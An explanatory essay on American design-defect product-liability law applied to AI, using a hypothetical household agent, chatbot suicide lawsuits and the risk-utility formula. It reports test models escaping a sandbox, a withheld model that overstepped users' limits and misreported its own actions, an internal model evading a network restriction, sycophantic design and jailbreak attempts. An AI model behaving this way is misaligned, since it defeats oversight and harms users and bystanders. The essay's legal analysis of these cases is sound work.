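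Owen's *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* surveyed recent US appeal decisions and found that courts generally described the test as weighing the product's risks against its utility. Read literally, this tells juries to weigh the whole product, which Owen considers a mistake. He argues that judges really want juries to weigh only the feature that the injured person says was missing, and that juries usually do so anyway. Owen (1997), *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, calls this "micro-balancing".

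The narrow comparison also stops courts from banning whole kinds of product. Alcoholic drinks do great harm, and removing the alcohol would make them safer, but it would also remove what most drinkers buy them for. If a jury could weigh all the harm from alcohol against all the enjoyment, it could in effect declare every bottle defective. Twerski and Henderson call this "category liability" and argue that such decisions belong to legislatures. They wrote the alternative-design requirement into Section 2(b) partly to prevent it.

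A very dangerous product can pass this test if nobody can suggest a workable improvement. The Restatement's commentary leaves room for an exception where a product is extremely dangerous and has very little social value. However, Twerski and Henderson found no court that had relied on the exception to impose category liability in its first ten years. It would be of little use against capable AI systems, whose value is usually high.

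### Versions 1 and 2 of the household agent

The test gives opposite results for the first two versions of the household agent, even though both lack the same kind of safeguard. Figures are again in dollars per user per year. We assume for now that the safeguard creates no new dangers.

| Version | Harm prevented (H) | Cost of the safeguard (C + U) | New dangers (N) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
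| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | No defect |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Defect |

Version 1's safeguard would cost three times as much as the harm it prevents, so the maker can leave it out. In Version 2, the safeguard would prevent $10 of expected harm and cost $8, so the maker has to include it. A court that weighed the whole product's benefits against its harms would miss the defect of leaving the safeguard out, since Version 2 is worth $1,000 to its user and causes only $20 of expected harm.

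A small change in the figures can reverse the result for Version 2. Suppose the confirmation step causes some families to miss urgent payments because nobody is awake to approve them, which adds $3 of expected harm. The right-hand side of the formula becomes $11, and leaving out the safeguard is no longer a defect. In a real lawsuit, the experts would probably argue about this kind of figure.

Even if Version 2 is found defective, an injured person can recover only if the missing safeguard would have prevented or reduced the injury, which accounts for $10 of the $20 in expected harm per user. With a million users, the maker would face up to $10 million a year in compensation if it left the safeguard out, compared with $8 million to include it. That gives it a reason to include the safeguard, provided that victims sue successfully and the law covers their losses. If it does, the other $10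 of expected harm per user stays with the victims, unless they can show some other defect. Weil's title calls this problem the "externalization of reasonable risks", meaning that a company can impose a reasonable risk on other people without paying for the resulting injuries.

The safeguard's cost rose from $3 to $8 between the two versions, but the harm it prevents rose faster, from $1 to $10. Rising risk can therefore turn an optional safeguard into a required one, so a maker that was right to leave a safeguard out of one version has to repeat the comparison for the next. The cost can also rise faster than the benefit, as it does for Version 3.

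### How many states follow the test

Twerski and Henderson surveyed American law as of early 2009. They counted 25 jurisdictions that clearly support Section 2(b), five by statute and the rest through court decisions. The table shows the main approaches they found. It omits a few states that use only consumer expectations.

| Approach | Where | What the injured person formally has to show |
|---|---|---|
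| Alternative required | 25 jurisdictions, including Texas, New Jersey, New York and Michigan | A reasonable alternative design |
| Alternative is one factor | Colorado, Illinois, Nevada, New Hampshire | That the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Two routes | 11 jurisdictions, including California, Florida and Ohio | Failure of either a consumer expectations test or a risk-utility test |
| No defined test | Missouri | That the product is "unreasonably dangerous" |

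The count of 25 includes some borderline states. Arkansas and Utah are counted because their courts ask for a safer alternative, although their statutes define a defective product by consumer expectations. Rhode Island is also counted, though its supreme court had only quoted Section 2(b) with apparent approval and had not yet held that an alternative is necessary.

Risk-utility can therefore be the usual American approach even though many states have not adopted the Restatement (Third). New Hampshire's supreme court chose risk-utility in 2001 but refused to require proof of an alternative design, which it thought too heavy a burden for injured people. Illinois also weighs risk against utility without always requiring an alternative. Its court in the Ford Escort case declined to adopt Section 2(b) as law but used the section's list of factors.

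Twerski and Henderson think this difference does not matter in practice. They argue that a product can fail a risk-utility test in only two ways: either the maker should have designed it differently, or nobody should have sold that kind of product at all. American courts almost always reject the second conclusion, so the plaintiff needs to show an alternative design, whatever the court calls its test. In states that use risk-utility for ordinary design cases, Twerski and Henderson report finding no decision in which a plaintiff reached a jury without evidence of an alternative design.

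The logic is persuasive for risk-utility, but it does not cover every American design claim. Twerski and Henderson cite in their footnotes a 2007 Florida appeal court decision that upheld a verdict against a cigarette company on the consumer expectations test, although the plaintiff had offered no evidence of a reasonable alternative. Reported decisions also leave out people who never sued because they could not afford an expert. Since the survey, Wisconsin's legislature adopted the alternative-design requirement in 2011, and Florida's supreme court rejected it in 2015.

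### Is the test negligence under another name?

Critics of Section 2(b) object that it gives up strict liability for designs while keeping the name "product liability." Stolker and Levine's *The Reasonable Alternative Design Test* (1997) has the subtitle "Back to Negligence?" Clune (2024) argues that product liability gave injured people a claim distinct from negligence and that the Restatement (Third) does not maintain that distinction. Clune also objects that the Restatement allows judges to dismiss cases before trial, so juries never weigh the factors.

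The test's supporters largely admit that it resembles negligence. In *Defectiveness Restated*, Owen (1996) describes the standard for designs and warnings as "simply negligence, wrapped in a strict liability shroud" and suggests that courts say so openly. Twerski and Henderson kept the words "negligence" and "fault" out of the main text of the Restatement because they feared that courts attached to strict liability would reject it. In a footnote, they add that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

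Twerski and Henderson defend the test by arguing that courts had been judging designs by their reasonableness for decades, whatever they called it. A judge's article, *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, similarly calls section 2(b) workable and says it preserves the essence of the older law. Twerski and Henderson also argue that genuine strict liability for designs would make manufacturers pay for all the harm their products cause. They think nobody could insure against that, because users would have too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument against making a knife maker pay for every cut finger, but it is less convincing against more modest changes, such as California's rule that the manufacturer must justify its design. That rule helps injured people without making the manufacturer pay for every accident.

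Section 2(b) still differs from negligence in some ways. A shop can be liable for a design it had no part in, because it is enough that a company earlier in the chain of distribution could have adopted the alternative design. But Wisconsin's supreme court complained in 2001 that the section made strict liability claims harder for injured people to prove than comparable negligence claims.

For AI, the most important difference may be that Section 2(b) judges the finished product, while negligence covers everything the company did. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes the design test a poor fit for many failures of AI companies. Developers discover much of a model's behaviour through training rather than designing it line by line, so the complaint may be that they tested too little before release. If the family with the burst pipe makes that complaint under Section 2(b), it also has to say how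 the extra testing would have changed the agent. Or suppose the maker employs people to review suspicious cancellations, and one of them ignores an alert about the heating contract. The family could sue for negligence, but it would struggle to show a design defect, because no change to the agent would have made the reviewer pay attention.

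## What counts as a safer alternative to a more capable AI system

A confirmation step is an easy alternative to judge because the maker can add it to Version 2 of the household agent without changing anything else. With a more capable system, an injured person can propose more alternatives, such as stronger safeguards, different training, limits on who could use it, a less capable version or no release at all. For each, a court would need to know whether the change was feasible when the maker sold the product, how much harm it would have prevented (H), how much money it would have cost (C), how much usefulness would have been lost (U) and what new dangers it would have created (N). The court could then compare these using the formula H > C + U + N.

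### Added safeguards

The most detailed proposals for safer designs so far come from the chatbot lawsuits. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) lists several for GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

OpenAI had already used one of the alternatives the Raines propose. They allege that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, it flatly refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. The Raines also propose ending dangerous conversations automatically, which they say OpenAI already did when users asked for copyrighted material. Other proposals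 include age checks and alerts to parents.

There is strong evidence that the first two proposals are feasible. A company can hardly claim that a rule it used to follow is impossible, and similar evidence helped the worker in the Rhode Island conveyor case. The timing also helps the Raines, because under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture", and the refusal rule is older than GPT-4o.

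The amount of harm these designs would have prevented is harder to estimate. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. So an automatic cut-off would probably have triggered many times. But Adam might have reworded his questions or gone to another chatbot.

Some evidence also suggests that safety restrictions make a chatbot less useful. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect mental health, and that this made it less useful to many users who had no such problems. The Raines quote the post to dispute it, denying that OpenAI ever made GPT-4o restrictive, but OpenAI could use the point about usefulness in its defence. False alarms would also make the system less useful. The Raines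 put the accuracy of OpenAI's detection software at up to 99.8%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, an automatic cut-off would interrupt 2,000 in every million, including some from novelists and nurses. OpenAI could reduce the number by acting only on high-confidence flags, but then Adam's messages would have triggered the cut-off 23 times instead of 377.

A flat refusal could also create a new danger if it leaves a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The Raines cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell a suicidal user that it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. A jury might find this gentler approach a better alternative than the old rule, although the Raines mainly ask for the old rule back.

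According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* ask for similar changes: a real refusal, robust crisis escalation, and safeguards already in use elsewhere. They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the user over to a human when no human was there. Such a message would add almost no cost, but it would also prevent almost no harm. A working handover needs trained staff at all hours, so the plaintiffs would have to justify a much higher cost.

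### Different training

The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over Alice Carrier's suicide, focuses more on the model's character than on its missing safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to flatter users and keep them talking. The obvious alternative is a model that flatters less. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5 made significant progress over GPT-4o on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and emotional reliance.

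But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died. Federal courts do not admit evidence of a later improvement to prove that the older design was defective, though they may admit it if the maker disputes that the improvement was feasible. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Even in California, OpenAI could argue that it did not know how to train the better model when it sold the old one. That argument is weaker for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, because a developer can rewrite them in an afternoon. Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt can plausibly count as part of a model's design.

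Training can sometimes make a model safer while it becomes more capable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

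A person injured by an agent that behaves like Mythos 5 could use these figures to argue that developers don't have to choose between capability and obedience. But the figures compare whole models, so they don't show which change in training made the difference or what it cost. The newest models also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes the newest models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

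OpenAI had the opposite experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Astra had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, but had become worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was difficult. Training an agent to stop more often would reduce overreach, but the agent would finish fewer jobs. Stopping early could also cause accidents, for instance if a household agent cancels a family's old insurance and gives up before buying the new policy.

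Developers can also limit particular skills. Help Net Security reports that while training the Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic limited its gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as making code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic says this did not weaken related abilities, including agentic coding. If a developer could do the same for a dangerous skill, ordinary customers would lose very little by using the safer alternative. Doing so is probably much harder for a skill that defenders also need, such as finding weaknesses in software.

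### Restricted access

In November 2026 Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) block a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead.

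For most people, the safeguards make Fable only slightly less useful. When the first Fable launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. Biologists are more affected, because Fable still blocks most biology research tasks. The safeguards also reduced privacy. In June Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks, and stored conversations can leak. It has since exempted some customers.

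The evidence on harm prevented is less clear. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic then suspended access to both models. When they returned in July, Fable had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

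Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model without such safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's ventilators. The victims could cite Fable as proof that a developer can screen cybersecurity requests and still have a product that people want. Industry practice also matters in negligence claims, where courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of carelessness (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). One company's practice is not yet a custom, however. Fable would not prove that the rival could have built equally good classifiers at a reasonable price, or that those classifiers would have stopped the criminals. It would also be weak evidence of what was feasible for a model sold in 2024.

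A victim of Mythos itself would have a harder case. If an approved organisation misused Mythos 5.2, the victim could argue that Anthropic should have sold that customer Fable. But some customers need Mythos for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, and Fable blocks this. The main complaint might instead be that Anthropic approved the wrong customer. Ramakrishnan argues that a design claim fits such a case badly. If a developer gives a dangerous but very useful model to somebody plainly unfit to have it, and no effective safeguard exists, the mistake is the decision to give access. Restricted access is therefore only partly a matter of design. Building two versions with different classifiers is a design choice, but checking applicants is a company procedure, to which negligence law is better suited.

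### A less capable version, or no release

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends Fable's restrictions by arguing that ordinary customers were never going to get Mythos, and that without the safeguards they would have had only Opus, Anthropic's less capable model. This is a good answer to customers who complain about blocked requests, but an injured person can use the same argument to ask why Anthropic did not sell everyone Opus instead.

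A company can also hold back a finished model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

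Not releasing a model is always feasible and prevents all the harm that customers' use would have caused, but it also gives up all the value the product would have had. Some risk remains because the developer still has the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 a different, internal OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover harm from internal use, because the company has not sold or distributed anything. The victims would have to prove negligence.

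The Astra decision could help somebody injured by a rival's agent with similar faults. It shows that a leading developer could test for overreach before release and that it found a level it was unwilling to sell. But a company may set its standard higher than the law does, to protect its reputation or avoid regulation, and Jain said that OpenAI's bar for released models is particularly high. The decision also doesn't identify a safer design. American courts almost always reject the argument that nobody should have sold a whole kind of product.

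If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, an injured user would have had a more promising alternative in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market and less deceptive in OpenAI's tests. But an older model is not always safer. Mint reports that OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate of rule-breaking was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2. The injured person has to show that the older version was safer overall, as in the case of the collapsing car seat.

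### Is a weaker model a different product?

A maker could object that a weaker model is a different product, not a safer design of the same one. American courts have accepted this kind of argument for vehicles. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger in a Volkswagen van suffered serious leg injuries when the van hit a telephone pole. She argued that its short front gave her less protection than an ordinary car would have. A federal appeals court overturned the judgment she had won. It reasoned that the short front gave buyers more room in a small, cheap vehicle, so the fair comparison was with other vans. The court added that people who buy a convertible can't expect it to protect them like a sedan if it rolls over. A fixed steel roof would make a convertible safer, but it would also make it a different kind of car.

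New York's highest court reasoned similarly about cigarettes in *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson* (2008). A smoker proposed cigarettes with less tar and nicotine as the safer design. She lost because she had not shown that they would satisfy ordinary smokers. The maker of the household agent could likewise argue that Version 2, which only pays bills and orders goods, will not satisfy a family that wants its savings managed.

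The best reply is that the maker has already sold Version 2. Volkswagen would have had to redesign its van and could have disputed whether the new design would work. The maker of the household agent already knows that Version 2 works, what it costs to run and how often it fails. Having already sold Version 2 is about as strong as proof of feasibility can be, and it also makes the extra money cost (C) close to zero.

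A software maker, unlike a carmaker, can also combine versions in one product. Anthropic, for example, sends blocked Fable requests to an older model and uses Fable for everything else. The household agent could likewise use Version 3 for most errands and Version 2 for the riskiest ones. It would be hard to describe that agent as a different product, because it would behave like Version 3 nearly all the time.

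Feasibility does not settle the case, because going back to an earlier version gives up whatever the upgrade added. In the formula, that loss is U. The van and cigarette cases fit the formula if we read them as cases in which U was very large. A court would then only need to ask how much usefulness the customer loses, without deciding where one product ends and another begins. Whether the versions are different products still matters in practice, because a judge who accepts that Version 2 is a different product may dismiss the claim before a jury hears any figures.

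### Version 3 under the formula

The table compares three alternatives to selling Version 3 as it is, in dollars per user per year. It assumes that none of the alternatives creates new dangers, and it ignores the rules that exclude many financial losses from product liability.

| Alternative to Version 3 | Harm prevented | Cost, including lost value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | 50 | 60 | No defect |
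| Sell Version 2 instead | 180 | 4,000 | No defect |
| Release nothing | 200 | 5,000 | No defect |

The safeguard fails by a small margin. Selling Version 2 instead of Version 3 would reduce expected harm from $200 to $20, but it would also reduce the agent's value from $5,000 to $1,000. The maker can therefore sell Version 3 without the safeguard, even though it does 100 times as much harm as Version 1. Version 2 is defective because a worthwhile safeguard was available for it, even though it does only a tenth as much harm as Version 3.

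The result depends on which improvements someone thinks of. Suppose the maker could restrict Version 3's programming skill to approved customers, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos. If the restriction would cost $70 and prevent $100 of the $150 in expected harm from an attack on a payment system, leaving it out would be a defect. Such an option may not exist, but a plaintiff's lawyer would do better to look for one than to argue for Version 2.

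A court might also count only some of the harm. Suppose Version 3 makes a bad investment for a family, and the family sues. This is a routine accident, the kind that accounts for $50 of the $200 in harm. If the safeguard reduces routine harm and disasters equally, by a quarter, it prevents $12.50 of routine harm and $37.50 of disaster, or $50 in total. The safeguard costs $60, so the family's case is close if the court counts both kinds of harm but looks hopeless if it counts only accidents like theirs.

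If the safeguard cost only $40, the outcome would depend on which harms the court counted. Leaving it out would be a defect if the court counted all $50 of prevented harm, but not if it counted only $12.50. Section 2(b) refers to the product's foreseeable risks in general, which favours counting all of it. Still, a judge may be reluctant to let a dispute over one bad investment turn into a trial about a national payment system. If the judge considers only the investment loss, no court will weigh the whole risk before a disaster happens, because nobody else will have an injury to sue over.

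### When the result flips

If harm keeps growing faster than value, a higher version eventually fails the test. In the example, each version is worth five times as much as the last and does ten times the harm, so version n is worth 200 × 5^(n−1) and does 2 × 10^(n−1) of harm.

To decide whether the maker should have stopped at the previous version, we need the difference between the two. Four fifths of each version's value is new, since the previous version was worth a fifth as much, and nine tenths of its harm is new. The step to version n therefore adds

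- value: 160 × 5^(n−1)
- harm: 1.8 × 10^(n−1)

For Version 3, this gives the $4,000 and $180 in the earlier table. The added harm exceeds the added value when

**1.8 × 10^(n−1) > 160 × 5^(n−1)**

Dividing both sides by 1.8 × 5^(n−1) leaves 2^(n−1) > 88.9. The left side is 64 for Version 7 and 128 for Version 8, so Version 8 is the first to fail.

| Step up to | Added value | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
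| Version 3 | 4,000 | 180 |
| Version 5 | 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Version 7 | 2,500,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Version 8 | 12,500,000 | 18,000,000 |

Someone injured by Version 8 could win by comparing it with Version 7 as the reasonable alternative, if the court accepts Version 7 as a version of the same product. Version 7 would still pass the test when compared with Version 6, even though it causes a million times as much harm as Version 1.

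The later rows illustrate a pattern and are not a forecast, since no household will ever get $12.5 million a year out of a software agent. Harm starts at 1% of value and doubles relative to value with each version, so several versions pass easily before one fails. Which version fails first depends heavily on the growth rates. If harm grew sevenfold with each version instead of tenfold, the first failure would be Version 15, and if it grew twentyfold, Version 5. If harm grew no faster than value, no version would fail this comparison.

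### Who bears the harm, and whose figures count

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who has them. Version 3's users get the $5,000 of value, but much of the $150 in expected disaster harm falls on people who never bought the agent, and the maker may be unable to compensate them. A user can decide that the convenience is worth the risk or switch to a safer agent. Someone whose pension payment disappears in the attack had no such choice and got nothing in return. Under this comparison, $4,000 of users' convenience still counts as a good reason to expose that person to the danger.

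Ramakrishnan worries that product liability makes this worse, because much of its doctrine takes the consumer's perspective. Carmakers already tend to favour passengers' safety over pedestrians', and AI developers have similar reasons to favour paying users. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is training that stops a downloadable model from helping to cause a pandemic but also makes it less useful for legitimate biology. Users may object to that training even though everybody else would want it. But bystanders can also benefit from a capable system. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing a model with powerful hacking skills could help defenders more than attackers. A fair calculation would have to include such benefits as well as the harm, but the table for Version 3 includes neither these benefits nor a way to estimate them.

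The parties would also dispute every number. The maker's economists would say that families value the agent highly, and the injured person's economists would reply that a cheaper or slower agent does most of the same work. Engineers would disagree about how often a safeguard interrupts people. The chance of the disaster would be the hardest number to settle. At 1 in 1,000 a year, Version 3's safeguard prevents $50 of expected harm, and the maker can leave it out. At 1 in 700, if the safeguard still removes a quarter of all harm, it prevents about $66, and leaving it out is a defect. Ten years of sales without a disaster would hardly help a jury choose between the two estimates, because the chance of seeing no disaster in that time is about 99.0% under the first and 98.6% under the second.

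## American tests that require no alternative design

Under the reasonable-alternative-design test, the maker of Version 3 can leave out the added safeguard, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. In some states, a person injured by Version 3 could still win without proposing a better design. They could argue that the agent was less safe than consumers expect, that it malfunctioned, or that it is so dangerous and has so little value that nobody should sell it.

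Two hypothetical injuries help compare these arguments. In the first, a family tells Version 3 to cut the electricity bill. The agent writes a program that switches off every device it classes as idle, including the grandfather's oxygen machine, and he suffers brain damage. In the second, criminals trick Version 3 into breaking into a hospital's network, the ventilators stop, and a patient dies.

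### Consumer expectations

Comment i to Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) defines an "unreasonably dangerous" product as one more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it. The Supreme Court of California noted in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) that the drafters wanted to protect sellers of products such as sugar, butter and liquor, whose health risks are familiar to everyone. Under this test, injured people don't have to propose an alternative design. But the test also protects makers of obviously dangerous products, even if they could easily have made those products safer.

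The same court had removed that protection in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site. When the load seemed to tip, his workmates shouted at him to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. The loader had no seat belt, no roll bar and no outriggers (arms that steady a machine on uneven ground). The trial judge told jurors that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants. The supreme court reversed the judgment. It held that a design is defective if either

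- the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or
- the design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The risk-benefit part shifts the burden of proof. Once Barker had shown that the loader's design caused the injury, the defendants had to justify the design. The court reasoned that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters that the maker knows best. Jurors also judge with hindsight, so a maker can lose even if its designers took reasonable care.

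This shift in the burden of proof could decide a case over Version 3, where the result depends on whether the yearly chance of disaster is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 700. If the jury could not choose between the two estimates, the injured person would lose in Texas, but the maker would lose in California. The shift helps the injured person much less if nobody can name a missing safeguard. Jurors would then probably compare the whole agent's value of $5,000 with its expected harm of $200, and the maker could easily prove that the benefits are greater.

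*Soule* limited the consumer expectations test. A jury awarded Terri Soule $1.65 million after a skidding car hit her Camaro near the left front wheel. She said that the wheel then broke free and smashed the floor into her feet, breaking both ankles. The Supreme Court of California let the award stand but said that the trial judge should not have offered jurors the consumer expectations test, because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in such a collision. The test is for cases in which people know from everyday experience that a design fell below minimum safety, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In those cases, the maker cannot bring experts to argue that the design's benefits justified its risks. In other cases, jurors have to weigh the risks and benefits.

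General Motors asked the court to abolish the consumer expectations test, partly because consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be. The court refused because it thought consumers have legitimate expectations about minimum safety, even for complex products.

The consumer expectations test can still be hard to use. Four days after Mallory Harcourt got her Tesla Model X, she left the key fob inside and a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear, which doesn't require pressing a start button, and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. Harcourt relied only on consumer expectations, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to drive a car. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), the California Court of Appeal accepted that this might be true but ruled against her. Almost every product injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, almost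 every product that injured someone would be defective. The court doubted that drivers have any settled idea of how a car should guard against toddlers, or that such an idea would apply to a car as unusual as this one.

New Jersey's courts are also cautious. They publish a standard jury instruction on consumer expectations, with a note that judges usually don't give it.

### What a jury would expect of an AI agent

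The maker of Version 3 would compare its agent to the Model X, as a new kind of product with unfamiliar safety features. The grandfather's lawyer would compare it to the car that explodes at a stoplight. The lawyer seems to have the better argument, because Harcourt's accident began with a misuse, while the family gave the agent the kind of errand its maker sells it for. Jurors can also understand without an engineer's testimony that an agent shouldn't switch off an oxygen machine to save electricity.

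The patient's family has a weaker case because few jurors have any experience of how well an agent should resist criminals who try to trick it. A California judge would probably tell the jurors to weigh risks and benefits instead.

Expectations can form as a product becomes familiar. *Harcourt* cites a 1995 decision that allowed the test for airbags because they were commonplace, and jurors who use chatbots every day may form similar expectations of AI. But an agent's abilities can change faster than people gain experience with it. Someone who has used Version 1 for years knows how a calendar assistant behaves, but can infer little from that about an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

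Advertising can raise consumers' expectations of a product before they have any experience with it. The Supreme Court of California traced the consumer expectations test partly to the law of warranty, under which putting a product on the market implies that it will do its job safely. A maker that advertises more jobs therefore implies that the product will do more jobs safely. If it advertises that Version 3 can run a home while the family sleeps, jurors may expect the agent to recognise an oxygen machine, which nobody would expect of Version 1. Selling a system as more capable can therefore make it defective for a mistake that consumers would have accepted in an earlier version.

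Disclaimers and licence terms may not undo this. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, observe that complaints about AI now focus on marketing as well as testing and missing safeguards. They say that disclaimers and licence terms get little attention at trial, where jurors hear that the company knew people would trust its system. These claims rest on the impressions of practising lawyers rather than a count of verdicts.

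Bad publicity about a product lowers what consumers expect of it. After OpenAI's disclosures about its agents, another maker could argue that ordinary consumers know agents sometimes overstep. In a state that applies only comment i's test, a danger could become so well known that makers are no longer liable for it. California's risk-benefit test prevents this. The court in *Barker* relied on an earlier case in which a power mower could be defective even though any buyer could see its unguarded hole.

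In the Connecticut case *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co* (1997), shipyard workers had permanently damaged their hands using vibrating tools. The toolmakers argued that the workers had to prove a feasible alternative design. The Connecticut Supreme Court refused to require one, though it ordered a new trial for another reason. Gordon Rees' *Connecticut Supreme Court Clarifies Standard* quotes the court's "modified" consumer expectations test, which views those expectations in light of factors that balance the design's usefulness against its risks.

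In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2016), a case about cigarettes allegedly designed to make smokers consume more each day, the Connecticut Supreme Court made the modified test the state's primary one. The common knowledge that smoking is dangerous did not bar the claim. Justice Zarella agreed with the result but wanted to replace both of Connecticut's tests with the Restatement (Third). Plaintiffs suing OpenAI similarly allege that the company designed GPT-4o to keep people talking. For Version 3, the modified test has a drawback that the ordinary test lacks, because it counts the agent's $5,000 of value in the maker's favour.

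### Malfunctions and Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, even if the injured person can't say what went wrong with the product. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and not solely due to causes other than a defect. The rule covers a new aircraft whose wings fall off. Ramakrishnan notes that many states have a similar rule, modelled on the negligence doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself").

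The grandfather could argue that an agent doesn't switch off an oxygen machine unless something is wrong with the agent. The maker would reply that even the best AI systems make occasional mistakes, so one mistake is poor evidence of a defect.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University and the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement's idea of a malfunction would punish developers for adding safety measures. The argument has five steps:

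1. Liability for manufacturing defects, meaning departures from the product's intended design, is strict.
2. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the Restatement also treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended.
3. This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate under particular physical conditions. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.
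4. Developers typically code AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". What they intend is therefore the safe outcome itself.
5. Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is then a departure from the developer's intention, and so a malfunction, even if the developer was careful and the failure was unavoidable.

Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax", because a developer that adds a safety measure has to pay whenever the measure is less than perfect.

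This could discourage a worthwhile safeguard, as in version 2 of the household agent. The agent's expected harm is $20 per user per year, and the added safeguard costs $8 and prevents $10 of that harm. Suppose the safeguard's coded goal is to prevent all $20, and victims recover whatever the law allows. The table gives the maker's total cost per user per year, including compensation.

| Liability rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
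|---|---|---|
| Design test alone | 10 | 8 |
| Design test plus perfection tax | 10 | 18 |
| Liability for all harm | 20 | 18 |

The design test alone gives the maker a reason to add the safeguard. The perfection tax also makes the maker pay for the $10 of harm that gets past the safeguard, so the maker does better by leaving it out. Strict liability for all harm does not have this effect, because adding the safeguard then saves the maker $2. The bad incentive arises when makers must pay for harm that gets past a safeguard but pay less, or nothing, for harm caused by leaving one out.

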